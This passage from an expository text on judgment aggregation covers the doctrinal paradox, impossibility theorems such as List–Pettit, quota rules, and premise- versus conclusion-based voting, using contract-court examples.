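A weaker condition, value restriction, is enough. It requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two statements that no voter approves together. In the contract case, only (1,1,1) combines p with q, only (1,0,0) combines p with "not r", and only (0,1,0) combines q with "not r". A court of consistent judges can therefore produce the paradox only if it has at least one judge of each of these three types.

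Some political theorists hope that discussion brings opinions into line in this way. List treats whether it does as an empirical question, with an answer that differs from group to group. An organiser who relies on discussion to do this is making a prediction about the voters, whereas the test on the constraint holds whatever the voters think, as long as each of them is consistent.

### The List–Pettit theorem

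A group might hope to escape the paradox by replacing majority voting with another separate count. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this cannot work if the new rule keeps four features:

- Any consistent opinions: the rule gives a result for every combination of consistent and complete ballots.
- A rational outcome: the result is always consistent and complete.
- One criterion for all statements: whether the group accepts a statement depends only on which voters approve that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.
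- Equal voters: exchanging two voters' ballots does not change the result.

No rule has all four features if the ballot contains two independent propositions p and q and at least one of "p and q", "p or q" and "if p then q". The third feature, systematicity, combines independence, which requires the group to decide each proposition separately, with neutrality, which requires it to use the same criterion for all of them.

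Endriss's handbook chapter gives a short proof for "p and q". Let the number of voters n be odd and at least three. Suppose that (n−1)/2 voters accept both p and q, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and the remaining (n−3)/2 accept neither. The statements p, q and "not both" then each have (n+1)/2 supporters. Since the rule ignores who the voters are and treats all statements alike, it must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, it must accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q" to be complete, which is also a contradiction.

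With three voters, these are the ballots of the three-judge court. The proof does not rely on (n+1)/2 being a majority, so raising or lowering the threshold does not help. With an even number of voters, even a single proposition can make the four requirements impossible to meet together. If half the voters accept it and half reject it, a rule that treats the voters equally and the two answers equally cannot choose.

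### Later theorems and the slide to dictatorship

Dropping the requirement that all voters count equally hardly helps. The contract case shows why, assuming the court must accept any proposition that all its judges accept.

A group of judges is decisive if the court accepts any statement that they approve and all the others reject. Suppose that groups C and D are both decisive, and that exactly the judges in C approve p and exactly those in D approve q. Every judge follows the law, so exactly those in both groups approve r. The court accepts p and q, so it must accept r, which makes the overlap of C and D decisive as well.

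Repeating this step leads to a smallest decisive group M, which cannot be empty because the court respects unanimity. If M had two or more members, then for any one of them, either that judge alone or all the other judges together would be decisive, because the court has to accept either p or "not p" and treats the two alike. If all the others were decisive, their overlap with M, which is M without that judge, would be decisive too. Either way, a group smaller than M would be decisive, which is impossible. M therefore consists of a single judge, and the court's position is always that judge's ballot.

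Later work identified precisely which logical links lead to such results. List's review sets out four theorems, all of which require the rule to handle any consistent ballots and to give a consistent and complete outcome:

| Links between the statements | Further requirements on the rule | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A minimally inconsistent set of three or more; in some such set, negating an even number of members removes the conflict | One criterion for all statements | Dictatorship, or always the reverse of one voter's ballot |
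| A minimally inconsistent set of three or more | One criterion for all statements; extra support never hurts | Dictatorship |
| Chains of implication lead from every statement to every other; negating an even number of members removes the conflict in some minimally inconsistent set | A separate decision on each statement; respect for unanimity | Dictatorship |
| Chains of implication lead from every statement to every other | A separate decision on each statement; respect for unanimity; extra support never hurts | Dictatorship |

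Each theorem is exact, meaning that other rules become possible when the links in the first column are missing. Dietrich and List showed in their paper on constraints that the contract case falls under the first row only because of the legal rule. Without that rule, p, q and r are unrelated and majority voting works. Reversing a ballot would not help the court, because the reverse of (1,0,0) is (0,1,1), which breaks the constraint.

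The chains in the last two rows may use other statements as background assumptions, as when p implies r given q. Such chains link all the statements in a ranking of three or more candidates, and the same argument proves Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, under similar conditions, only a dictatorship can always turn individual rankings into a group ranking. Without such chains, a group can divide its agenda and decide each part by a different rule. In an example from Endriss's handbook chapter, one judge decides everything about p, q and "p and q", while the whole court votes on an unrelated proposition by majority.

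In the contract case no chain leads from "not p" back to p, so the last two rows do not apply, and a separate count without a dictator does exist. Let m(p), m(q) and m(r) be the numbers of votes the court requires to accept each proposition, and suppose it accepts the negation whenever a proposition falls short. To avoid finding liability while rejecting a premise, m(r) must be at least as large as m(p) and m(q). Dietrich and List's inequalities for {p, q, not r} add the requirement

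m(p) + m(q) ≥ n + m(r).

All of this holds only if the three thresholds equal n, so the court must require unanimity for each premise and for liability. A single judge can then block any of them. The outcome for the three judges is (0,0,0), which none of them believes.

Dietrich and List give a similar example, in which a government votes on whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether the first justifies the second. If the third proposition is "act if and only if the country has the weapons", no thresholds guarantee a consistent and complete outcome. If it is "act if the country has the weapons", one solution is for the government to accept that the weapons exist only if all its members agree, but to accept that it should act if even one member says so. They call this rule questionable.

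Requiring separate decisions on only the simplest propositions doesn't always avoid dictatorship either. List reports a 2008 theorem by Mongin that, for some agendas, dictatorship is the only rule left if the group must also respect unanimous judgments on compound statements.

The results also extend to statements about necessity. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, consider voters who judge only whether one underlying proposition is necessarily true, necessarily necessarily true, and so on. The links between these statements depend on how possible worlds connect to one another, in this case around a ring. For suitable rings, a rule that respects unanimity and treats every statement and its negation symmetrically must be a dictatorship.

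### Asking less of the outcome

A group can give up completeness, leaving some propositions undecided, but how much it gains depends on what else it requires. List reports that if the group must still accept everything that follows from what it has accepted, these theorems yield oligarchies instead of dictatorships. In an oligarchy, the group accepts a statement when every member of some fixed set of voters accepts it. Making everyone an oligarch treats the voters equally but also gives each one a veto. In the three-judge court, no statement about p, q or r has unanimous support, so the court would leave all three undecided.

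A group that only has to avoid contradicting itself can use supermajorities, though some difficulties remain. If voters' ballots may be incomplete too, as approval ballots often are, a further theorem by Dietrich and List suggests that avoiding dictatorship requires different criteria for accepting a proposition and for rejecting it.

### When the ballots may break the constraint

All these theorems assume consistent voters. Endriss's 2018 theorem drops the assumption that ballots and outcomes obey the same constraint. He proved that, for an odd number of voters, majority voting always gives an acceptable outcome if and only if two conditions hold. First, every permitted ballot would itself be an acceptable outcome. Second, every requirement on the outcome that involves three or more propositions and cannot be simplified follows from a requirement on the ballots that involves at most two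 propositions.

The first condition is necessary because voters could all cast the same ballot, and majority voting would then return that ballot. If the court allows the ballot (1,1,0) and all five judges cast it, the outcome is (1,1,0).

The second condition also relies on overlapping majorities. Suppose every ballot must support project A or B, and at least one of C, D and E, while the outcome must include at least one of A, B and C. Majority voting could violate either constraint if it applied to both ballots and outcomes, because each includes a requirement on three projects. But here each of the n voters supports A or B, so those two projects together receive at least n votes. If n is odd, at least one of them has a majority, so the outcome meets its constraint. If each voter only had to support at least one of A, B and C, a third of the voters could choose each project and all three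 would fail.

In the contract case, settling one premise in advance can meet the condition. If both parties agree that the defendant did the action, the form fixes q as true and the law reduces to "r if and only if p". As long as the form also prevents judges from breaking that simpler rule, majority voting on each proposition gives consistent results.

If the form permits every combination of ticks, the first condition fails for any constraint that excludes at least one of them. The guarantee is then lost even if most voters hold consistent opinions, although a bad outcome may be unlikely.

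The impossibility theorems still apply when ballots can be inconsistent. A rule that worked for all ballots would also work when every ballot was consistent, which the theorems rule out. Many of the theorems leave dictatorship as the only solution, but it fails here too, because the dictator may cast the inconsistent ballot (1,1,0).

A separate count cannot follow the dictator when the dictator is consistent and depart from the dictator otherwise. It decides p from the approvals of p alone, and any pattern of those approvals could come from consistent judges. The same is true of q and r. The rule therefore has to treat each proposition as it would if all the judges were consistent, so it copies the dictator's judgments even when they contradict each other.

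### How little a separate count can respond to

For the contract case, a short argument shows how much is lost when voters may cast any ballot and the court must still answer every question. The argument holds even if some voters count more than others and the propositions are treated differently.

Let f, g and h be the rules by which the court decides p, q and r. Each depends only on the approvals of its own proposition, and the outcome is (f, g, h). Since judges may tick the boxes in any combination, the approvals of p place no limit on those of q or r. The possible outcomes therefore form a product set, which contains every combination of a possible answer on p, one on q and one on r. For example, if f and g can each give both answers, all four combinations of answers on p and q can occur.

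This product set must fit inside the four acceptable outcomes, 111, 100, 010 and 000. If the answers on p and q can both vary, the set includes 110 when r can be 0 and 001 when r can be 1, and both break the constraint. If p and r can both vary, the set includes 101 when q can be 0 and 011 when q can be 1, which also break it. The same reasoning excludes varying q and r together.

The judges' votes can therefore affect the court's answer on at most one of the three propositions. That proposition cannot be r, because changing r alone always makes an acceptable outcome unacceptable. At best, the court holds a real vote on p and always answers "no" to q and r, or holds a real vote on q and always answers "no" to p and r. Either way, the defendant wins however the judges vote.

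Other constraints allow more questions to be decided by separate votes. A council that can afford two of three projects can vote separately on two of them if it never funds the third. In general, the organiser has to fix the answers to some questions so that every combination of answers to the rest is acceptable. The outcomes that remain possible then form a product set.

### A safe quota

The product argument assumes that the court rejects every proposition it does not accept. If the court may leave propositions undecided, it can accept statements only when their support is high. A quota rule sets a threshold of support for each statement. Dietrich and List proved that, when voters are consistent, quota rules are the only separate counts that treat voters equally, never drop a statement because it gained a supporter, and never fix a statement's result in advance.

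If voters are consistent, the safe threshold depends on k, the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. Each voter rejects at least one of the set's k statements, so the shares of voters supporting each statement add up to at most k − 1. The statements therefore cannot all have support above (k−1)/k, and accepting only statements with support above that level avoids a contradiction. For k = 3, the level is two-thirds, so with 30 voters a quota of 21 always avoids a contradiction, but a quota of 20 does not.

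The same count works when some voters are inconsistent. Suppose that a share e of the voters may approve all k statements. Everyone else approves at most k − 1 of them, so the combined support is at most

(k − 1)(1 − e) + ke = k − 1 + e.

A group that accepts only statements with support above

(k − 1 + e)/k

therefore never accepts the whole set. The table rounds these thresholds to one decimal place:

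| Size of the set | No inconsistent voters | e = 10% | e = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| k = 3 | 66.7% | 70% | 80% |
| k = 4 | 75% | 77.5% | 85% |
| k = 11 (ten premises and the denial of their conclusion) | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.5% |

The first row shows that when some voters are inconsistent, majority voting can violate even constraints it would always satisfy if every voter were consistent. Suppose the constraint rules out passing both project A and project B, but 10 per cent of voters approve both, 44 per cent approve only A, 44 per cent approve only B, and 2 per cent approve neither. Each project has 54 per cent approval, so majority voting passes both, while a threshold of 55 per cent passes neither.

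In an example with k = 3 and e = 0.1, 10 per cent of the judges on a large court cast (1,1,0), and 30 per cent cast each of (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). The statements p, q and "not r" each have exactly 70 per cent support. With any threshold below 70 per cent, the court would accept all three, so the bound cannot be lowered.

The five-judge court is also exactly at the limit. Judges 4 and 5 bring e to 40 per cent, so the threshold is 80 per cent, and p, q and "not r" each have the support of four judges in five. None exceeds the threshold, so the court leaves all three open. If the form had a separate box for "reject" and judges 4 and 5 had skipped r, neither would have approved "not r", and e would be zero for this set. A clearer ballot can therefore lower the threshold as well as show what the voters meant.

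The thresholds need not be equal, as long as those for each minimally inconsistent set add up to at least k − 1 + e. With e = 0.1, a court could require more than 60 per cent for p and for q and more than 90 per cent for "not r", because these add up to 2.1. It would then accept the premises more easily but seldom declare the defendant not liable.

The organiser has to choose e before the vote, for instance from earlier ballots or a trial run. If more voters than expected break the constraint, the guarantee no longer holds. Calculating e from the ballots would avoid the guess, but the result on p would then depend on what voters said about q and r, so the rule would no longer count each proposition separately.

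The drawback of a high quota is that many questions go unanswered. In the three-judge court, a threshold above two-thirds leaves every proposition undecided. List notes that bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, may accept this, but small minorities can then block any decision.

A group may also accept premises without accepting what follows from them. Suppose 42 per cent of judges cast (1,1,1), 29 per cent cast (1,0,0) and 29 per cent cast (0,1,0). With a threshold of 70 per cent, the court accepts both premises, which each have 71 per cent support, but neither r nor "not r". If it then infers r from the premises, it finds the defendant liable although 58 per cent of its judges disagree.

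Dietrich and List proved that, when k is 3 or more, unanimity is the only uniform quota that avoids this gap. Their result assumes that the judges are consistent. If every judge approves the premises p and q but one leaves the conclusion r blank, even unanimity accepts p and q without r.

### How often the paradox arises

A rule that can fail may still fail too rarely to matter. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated the risk for the contract case. He assumed that all judges are consistent, that each has the same chances of casting the four acceptable ballots, and that they vote independently. Some of his results for odd numbers of judges are:

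| Chances of (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,0) | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 26%, 25%, 25%, 24% | 9.8% | 23.7% | 33.6% | 54.3% |
| 24%, 27%, 25%, 24% | 9.7% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 49%, 20%, 20%, 11% | 11.8% | 35.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 51%, 20%, 20%, 9% | 12.2% | 34.3% | 42.0% | 26.3% |
| 33%, 33%, 33%, 1% | 21.6% | 61.9% | 99.9% | about 100% |

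Slight differences between the chances of the four ballots hardly matter in small courts, but they largely determine whether a paradox occurs in large ones, where the actual shares of the ballots tend to be close to their expected values. If those expected values give each premise more than half of the votes and the conclusion less than half, the probability of a paradox approaches 1 as the court grows. If either premise is expected to get less than half, or the conclusion more than half, the probability approaches 0. The fourth and fifth rows differ by two percentage points, but one meets the first condition and the other meets the second.

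List also considered judges who are trying to find the truth. Suppose that both premises are true and that each judge independently has a 65 per cent chance of being right about each one. A large court will almost certainly have majorities for both premises, but only about 42 per cent of the judges will be right about both, so a majority will reject liability. When both premises are true, the paradox becomes nearly certain as the court grows if the judges' accuracy on each premise is between 50 per cent and the square root of one-half, or about 71 per cent. Its probability falls towards zero if their accuracy on both is higher than that, or if at least one premise is false and the judges are right more often than not.

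With k premises, the upper limit rises to the k-th root of one-half, about 93 per cent for ten premises. A large group of fairly competent people judging a long argument is therefore at high risk of the doctrinal paradox if all the premises are true. Under comparable assumptions, the chance of a Condorcet cycle in an election falls to zero, and List concludes that the doctrinal paradox is probably more common. He offers little evidence from real votes. He points to the three environmental measures in California's 1990 referendum, but no conclusion depended on them.

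The assumption that all judges have the same chances of casting each ballot is doubtful for a court with ideological camps. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, relaxed it with a method called smoothed analysis. An imaginary adversary assigns each voter a probability distribution from a given set, so voters' underlying views may be related in any way, and only the random variation around them is independent. Their theorem covers any number of premises, any conclusion that the premises determine, and any quota rule. It gives four possibilities for the highest probability of a paradox that the adversary can bring about among n voters:

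- It is zero, because no combination of ballots produces a paradox.
- It shrinks exponentially as n grows.
- It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- It does not shrink towards zero.

The lowest probability the adversary can bring about falls into the same four classes. The third class covers the special case where the conclusion repeats or reverses one premise and their thresholds match, so a paradox can arise only from ties or near-ties. When the conclusion depends on two premises, as in the contract case, the risk either becomes negligible very quickly as the group grows or stays substantial. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, every voter has at least a 64 per cent chance of accepting both premises, and the risk shrinks exponentially.

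Combining two groups can create a paradox that neither group has alone. Suppose that in one large camp 40 per cent of judges accept both premises, 50 per cent accept only p, 5 per cent accept only q and 5 per cent accept neither. Its majority position is (1,0,0). A second camp of the same size has the same shares with p and q exchanged, so its majority position is (0,1,0). In the combined court, 67.5 per cent of judges accept each premise but only 40 per cent accept liability, so the majority position is (1,1,0), which is inconsistent.

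Liu and Xia's theorem assumes that every voter has at least some minimum probability of giving each possible set of answers on the premises, and it excludes voters whose random errors are linked, for example because they copied one another. It describes how the risk changes as a group grows, so it is of little use for a court of three or five. Liu and Xia ran a million simulated votes for each assignment of distributions they tested, and the results matched the theorem, but they note that records of real cases are scarce.

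Both studies leave out inconsistent voters. List argues that including them would only make contradictory outcomes more likely. This is true if all eight ballots in the contract case are equally probable. The majorities on p, q and r then behave like three separate coin tosses, and four of the eight possible results break the constraint. The risk of a contradiction is therefore 50 per cent for any odd number of judges, compared with at most 25 per cent when the four consistent ballots are equally probable. But some inconsistent ballots have the opposite effect. Judges who vote (1,1,0) make a contradiction more likely, whereas Justice White's (0,1,1) in *Union Gas* removed one.

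## Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

A court can avoid contradicting itself by counting only the votes on the premises or only those on the conclusion. In the premise-based procedure, the court derives the conclusion from the majority votes on the premises, whereas in the conclusion-based procedure it makes no finding on the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls these procedures issue-by-issue and case-by-case voting.

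### The two verdicts

For the five judges, the procedures give opposite verdicts:

| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Votes counted | p passes 4–1, q passes 4–1 | r fails 1–4 |
| Next step | Apply the legal rule: p and q give r | None |
| Verdict | Liable | Not liable |
| Findings on the premises | Both true | None |

A court that votes on the premises ignores the answers on r, so the ballots of judges 4 and 5 look the same as that of judge 1, who finds the defendant liable. A court that votes on the conclusion ignores the answers on p and q, so those two ballots look the same as those of judges 2 and 3, who do not find the defendant liable. Either way, the court does not notice that the ballots of judges 4 and 5 break the constraint.

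When every ballot is consistent, the procedures disagree only in a doctrinal paradox, where premise voting makes the defendant liable and conclusion voting does not. Inconsistent ballots make other disagreements possible. If all five judges cast (1,1,0), the procedures disagree in the same way, even though the judges are unanimous on every question. If all five cast (0,0,1), conclusion voting makes the defendant liable and premise voting does not.

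In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List explains how the two procedures avoid the impossibility theorems that apply when each proposition is counted separately. Premise voting makes the result on r depend on the approvals of p and q. Conclusion voting removes the premises from the agenda, so the group decides only one proposition and cannot contradict itself. List also calculates that, if every probability distribution over the four consistent ballots is equally likely, the chance that the procedures disagree approaches 12.5 per cent as the group grows.

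Premise voting requires a constraint under which every combination of answers on the premises is possible and settles the conclusion. A council that can afford only two of three projects has no such premises, because rejecting one project doesn't settle whether to fund the others.

### Reasons for voting on the premises

People usually expect someone who acts to be able to give reasons that fit together. List describes a view of democracy, which he calls the comprehensive deliberative account, under which groups must meet the same standard. On this view, a majority for an outcome is not enough to make it legitimate, since the majority may have acted on a passing passion. The group must also decide on its reasons and be able to defend them in public.

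A court's reasons matter beyond the case at hand. Cariani (2013), in *Aggregating with Reason(s)*, quotes Gabriella Pigozzi's argument that a convicted defendant has a right to know the reasons and that these reasons are "patterns for future verdicts". If another dispute arises next year over the same clause, a court that voted on the premises has already found, by four votes to one, that the clause forbids the action, while a court that voted on the conclusion has said only that one defendant was not liable.

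A court can vote on the conclusion and still publish an opinion. Moen's *Collectivizing Public Reason* describes how the justices of the United States Supreme Court vote only on the outcome, after which a member of the majority writes the justification. But most of the justices may disagree with that justification. In the three-judge court, judges 2 and 3 form the majority against liability. Judge 2 would write that the defendant did not do the action, and judge 3 that the contract did not forbid it. Whichever of them writes the opinion, the other two judges reject its explanation.

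### Reasons for voting on the conclusion

People who agree on what to do may disagree about why. In one of List's examples, three legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Any one of these reasons would be sufficient, but each gets only one vote out of three. Premise voting therefore rejects all three reasons, and so rejects the protection that every legislator supports. It can also impose a decision that everyone opposes, as it did with the pay sacrifice in the example of the three workers.

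List calls the view behind conclusion voting the minimal liberal account. On this view, a group should decide what to do and leave its members' reasons private. Once people agree on an action, they may not need to agree on the reasons, and seeking that further agreement can divide them. An atheist environmentalist may vote to protect a habitat, but not to declare that doing so respects God's creation.

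As with separate counts, a high enough quota stops premise voting from imposing a conclusion that everyone rejects. If the conclusion requires k premises, a threshold above (k−1)/k for each premise is enough. This again depends on the ballots being consistent. If all five judges cast (1,1,0), both premises pass unanimously, so premise voting produces a finding of liability at any threshold, even though no judge approved it.

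Members may also care more about the outcome than about the reasons. Pigozzi, Slavkovik and van der Torre, in *A complete conclusion-based procedure for judgment aggregation*, give the example of a university department hiring a lecturer. They propose that the group first decide the conclusion by majority and then choose reasons for it. From the sets of answers on the premises that would support the conclusion, the group chooses the one that has the fewest disagreements with the members' own answers.

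In the five-judge court, the first step gives "not liable". The premises can then be (1,0), (0,1) or (0,0), which have five, five and eight disagreements with the ballots. Because (1,0) and (0,1) tie, the court can say that exactly one premise is false, but not which one. Either choice would also contradict four of the five judges on one premise. Pigozzi and colleagues find the same tie in their hiring example.

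The choice between the procedures also affects how often a group reaches the right answer and whether its members have reason to vote insincerely.

### Who chooses the premises?

The law determines which propositions the court treats as premises, but many groups have no such guide. In Cariani's example, a university administration is considering a basketball programme, a volleyball programme and a new training space, which it must buy if it starts both programmes. One administrator may see the two programmes as a reason to buy the space. Another may want basketball but not the expense of a new space, and see those preferences as a reason to reject volleyball.

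Suppose that three administrators vote as the three judges did. One wants both programmes and the space, one wants only basketball, and one wants only volleyball. Each programme then has two votes and the space has one. The outcome depends on which two questions the administration treats as premises:

| Questions decided by vote | Results | What follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball and volleyball | Yes, yes | Buy the space | Both programmes and the space |
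| Basketball and the space | Yes, no | No volleyball | Basketball only |
| Volleyball and the space | Yes, no | No basketball | Volleyball only |

Whoever chooses the premises can therefore choose the outcome. Moen asks why a group should put the premises first if it has no good reason to treat them differently from the conclusion.

The same conclusion can have more than one set of premises. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, argue that a rule should give the same result for equivalent framings of a problem, which premise voting doesn't always do. In a 2007 talk with the same title, Cariani and colleagues discussed an example from Bovens and Rabinowicz in which the conclusion is "A and B have the same answer, and so do C and D". Suppose three voters all accept the part about C and D, but answer (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) on A and B. If A and B are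 the premises, both pass, so they have the same answer and the conclusion follows. If "A and B have the same answer" is itself a premise, only one voter accepts it, and the conclusion fails.

In his 2013 article, Cariani also argues that an ordinary ballot contains too little information for a group to find its reasons. He compares two cases:

- Two stockbrokers expect a client's portfolio to rise by 5 per cent. One expects all the gain to come from the shares of one company, and the other expects it to come from those of another.
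- Two people see someone in the distance and conclude from the person's size and speed that it is a child. One thinks it is a boy, and the other thinks it is a girl.

The approvals have the same pattern in both cases, so a rule that counts only approvals must treat the two cases alike, even though the stockbrokers' disagreement undermines their shared conclusion much more than the observers' disagreement does.

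Cariani's solution is to have voters report which of their opinions they base on which others. Under his "cohesive majority" rule, a group accepts a statement only if more than half of its members accept it for the same reason. The group can then accept that the person is a child without accepting that the portfolio will rise. His "discounting majority" rule compares the number of members who reject a statement with the largest number who accept it for the same reason. Under this rule, the group accepts both conclusions, because nobody rejects either.

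In the three-judge court, judges 2 and 3 reject liability for different reasons, so neither rule accepts "not r". If the judges accept the premises directly, without basing them on other propositions on the ballot, both premises pass and liability remains undecided. If the accepted statements are consistent, Cariani would let the court add whatever follows from them. The defendant is then liable, as under premise voting, but nobody has to label the premises in advance.

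But neither rule guarantees consistency. Suppose judges 4 and 5 both reject liability because of the same unlisted defence. They then outnumber judge 1, the only judge who accepts liability, so the discounting rule accepts "not r" along with both premises. Cariani can guarantee a consistent result only by raising the threshold, as with quota rules, but a higher threshold leaves more questions undecided.

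### Voters who reject the linking rule

Judges 4 and 5 may actually believe that the contract forbade the action and that the defendant did it, but deny that this is enough for liability. If so, any mistake they made is about the law rather than logic.

Premise voting counts such voters' approval of p and q towards a verdict they reject, using a rule they don't accept. If judges 4 and 5 had denied both premises, each premise would have failed by three votes to two and the defendant would have won. Conclusion voting counts their opposition to liability but doesn't record their objection to the rule. It also miscounts them if they left r blank because they thought it followed automatically. In that case they supported liability, and the true count on r was three to two in favour.

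One remedy is to put the rule itself on the ballot. List notes that group members can disagree about the logical relation between premises and conclusion, and that the agenda can include this relation as a further proposition d, "the defendant is liable if and only if both premises are true". Suppose that judges 1, 2 and 3 accept d, and that judges 4 and 5 reject it. All five ballots are now consistent, including the two that were defective, but majorities accept p, q and d and reject r, so the court faces a true doctrinal paradox.

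If the court treats d as a third premise, d passes by three votes to two and the defendant is liable. Judges 4 and 5 lose, but this time in a vote on the point they dispute. If one more judge had rejected d, the defendant would have won, because when the other two premises are true, d can be false only if r is false.

In *Judgment Aggregation and Subjective Decision-Making*, Miller (2008) studies voters who each have their own way of reasoning from the premises to the conclusion. He proves that only a type of unanimity rule can guarantee that the group's decision is consistent with its supporting reasons, and only for a small class of reasoning methods. The paradox can therefore arise even when voters do not all accept the same rule linking the premises to the conclusion.

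A hiring panel shows why a group may have no reasoning rule of its own. Ann will hire only candidates who are good at both teaching and research, Ben looks only at research, and Cem looks only at teaching. The table gives their judgments of two candidates, with teaching first and research second:

| | First candidate | Hire? | Second candidate | Hire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1,1) | Yes | (0,1) | No |
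| Ben | (0,1) | Yes | (1,0) | No |
| Cem | (1,0) | Yes | (1,1) | Yes |
| Majority | (1,1) | Yes | (1,1) | No |

A majority considers each candidate good at teaching and research, but the panel would hire only the first. Each member applied their own rule correctly, but no single rule applied to the panel's majority judgments could explain both decisions. Miller notes that voters choose political representatives in a similar way, and concludes that only a unanimity rule can guarantee representation that reflects the electorate's views.

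### Letting members dispute the rule

In *Collective decision-making with individual confidence scores in the decision rule*, Benamara, Kaci and Pigozzi let the members' confidence in the rule determine which procedure the group uses. Each member answers the questions and gives each premise a weight between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the conclusion. A member's weights sum to at most 1, and the sum is the member's confidence in the rule. A low sum means the member thinks the rule leaves out something important.

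The group sets a threshold t and proceeds as follows:

1. Members whose confidence is at least t must answer the conclusion according to the rule, leaving out any premise to which they gave a weight of zero.
2. Members whose confidence is below t may reject the conclusion even if they accept every premise. They must reject it if they reject any premise to which they gave some weight.
3. The group averages the members' confidence. If the average is at least t, it votes on the premises. Otherwise, it votes on the conclusion.

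In one of Benamara and colleagues' examples, a member of a research funding board agrees that a project is good, original and useful, but gives these criteria a combined weight of 0.4. Because the threshold is 0.5, the member may still vote against funding. That ballot would be inconsistent with the rule.

Suppose that the five judges use this procedure, and that judges 4 and 5 doubt the rule:

| | Weight of p | Weight of q | Confidence | Answers on p, q, r |
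|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (1,1,1) |
| Judge 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (1,0,0) |
| Judge 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0,1,0) |
| Judge 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | (1,1,0) |
| Judge 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | (1,1,0) |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 | |

With a threshold of 0.5, the court votes on the premises and finds the defendant liable, so it still overrides judges 4 and 5. With a threshold of 0.7, it votes on the conclusion and the defendant wins. The outcome depends on the threshold, but the procedure doesn't specify how to choose one. The group should at least set the threshold before anyone votes.

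Members can also be neutral on a question or abstain altogether. A neutral answer counts for the majority side on that question, or for the side with more weight if the vote is tied. Someone who abstains gives no answers or weights. The group reports the share of eligible members who voted as a measure of the decision's legitimacy, and may declare the result invalid if too few took part.

Abstaining is a poor way to protest against the rule. If judges 4 and 5 abstain, the average no longer includes their doubts and rises to 1. The court then votes on the premises whatever the threshold, both premises pass by two votes to one, and the defendant is liable. The protest shows only in the legitimacy score, which is 0.6.

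The procedure suits a funding board better than a court, because judges normally have to apply the law even if they disagree with it. Benamara and colleagues describe the original court case as one in which every judge fully accepts the rule or must act as if they did.

### What people prefer

In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, Bonnefon asked 1,092 people how a company's seven administrators should decide whether to move an employee to a new position. The position called for someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young, and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Participants indicated on a five-point scale whether they preferred voting on the separate criteria or on the whole profile.

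Each participant read one of four versions. The position was either much coveted or one that nobody wanted, and the criteria either went together easily or, as with youth and long management experience, did not. The table shows how many participants strictly preferred voting on the separate criteria:

| Position | Criteria | Participants | Preferred premise voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Compatible | 290 | 35% |
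| Unwanted | Hard to combine | 293 | 42% |
| Coveted | Compatible | 253 | 50% |
| Coveted | Hard to combine | 256 | 52% |

People favoured voting on the criteria more when the position was a reward, because that method would give the employee the position. The compatibility of the criteria had a smaller effect. Simplicity mattered most. Participants generally found a single vote on the profile simpler, and those who felt this more strongly were more inclined to prefer it. Some of the remaining participants chose the middle of the scale rather than favouring conclusion voting.

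In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) then tested whether the same person would switch procedures when the wording changed. In the first experiment, 260 people saw seven experts' judgments of whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated". Again, four experts attributed each quality to the employee, but only two attributed both. After two short unrelated tasks, participants saw the same table with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated". With the positive wording, 61 per cent accepted the result of premise voting, that the employee was competent and motivated, but only 45 per cent accepted its result with the negative wording, that the employee was incompetent and unmotivated.

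The second experiment, with 244 other people, replaced "and" with "or". Each quality now had three votes out of seven, but five experts thought the employee had at least one of them, so this time conclusion voting led to the favourable result. When the wording was positive, 57 per cent of participants chose conclusion voting, compared with 44 per cent when it was negative. In both experiments, most participants chose the result kinder to the employee. Bonnefon suggests that the wording may change which error people worry about, such as wrongly calling someone incompetent or wrongly denying that someone is competent.

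Participants always saw the positive version first, so the order may have contributed to the shift. They were also judging other people's votes, all of which were consistent, so the experiments don't show how people would treat a (1,1,0) ballot. But the experiments suggest that a group that sees the ballots before choosing a procedure may choose the one that gives the verdict it likes. Bonnefon warns that anyone who controls the wording could use it to promote the procedure that suits them.

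## Choosing the consistent outcome that agrees most with the ballots

Premise voting and conclusion voting each leave some answers uncounted. A group can instead count every answer on every ballot and choose the consistent outcome that matches the most answers.

### The maximum-agreement rule

Suppose that n voters each answer m propositions. For an outcome c and a ballot B, let a(c,B) be the number of propositions on which c and B give the same answer. From the outcomes that meet the constraint, the maximum-agreement rule chooses the outcome c with the largest total

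a(c,B₁) + a(c,B₂) + … + a(c,Bₙ).

The constraint applies only to c, not to the ballots, so a clerk can count (1,1,0) like any other, without making it consistent first.

Each answer either matches or differs, so the outcome that agrees most with the ballots also disagrees with them least. The Hamming distance between two positions is the number of propositions on which they differ, and many researchers define the rule as minimising the sum of these distances. Others reached the same rule by different routes. In *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018) found it in the literature as the median rule, the prototype rule, the maximum weighted agenda rule and the simple scoring rule.

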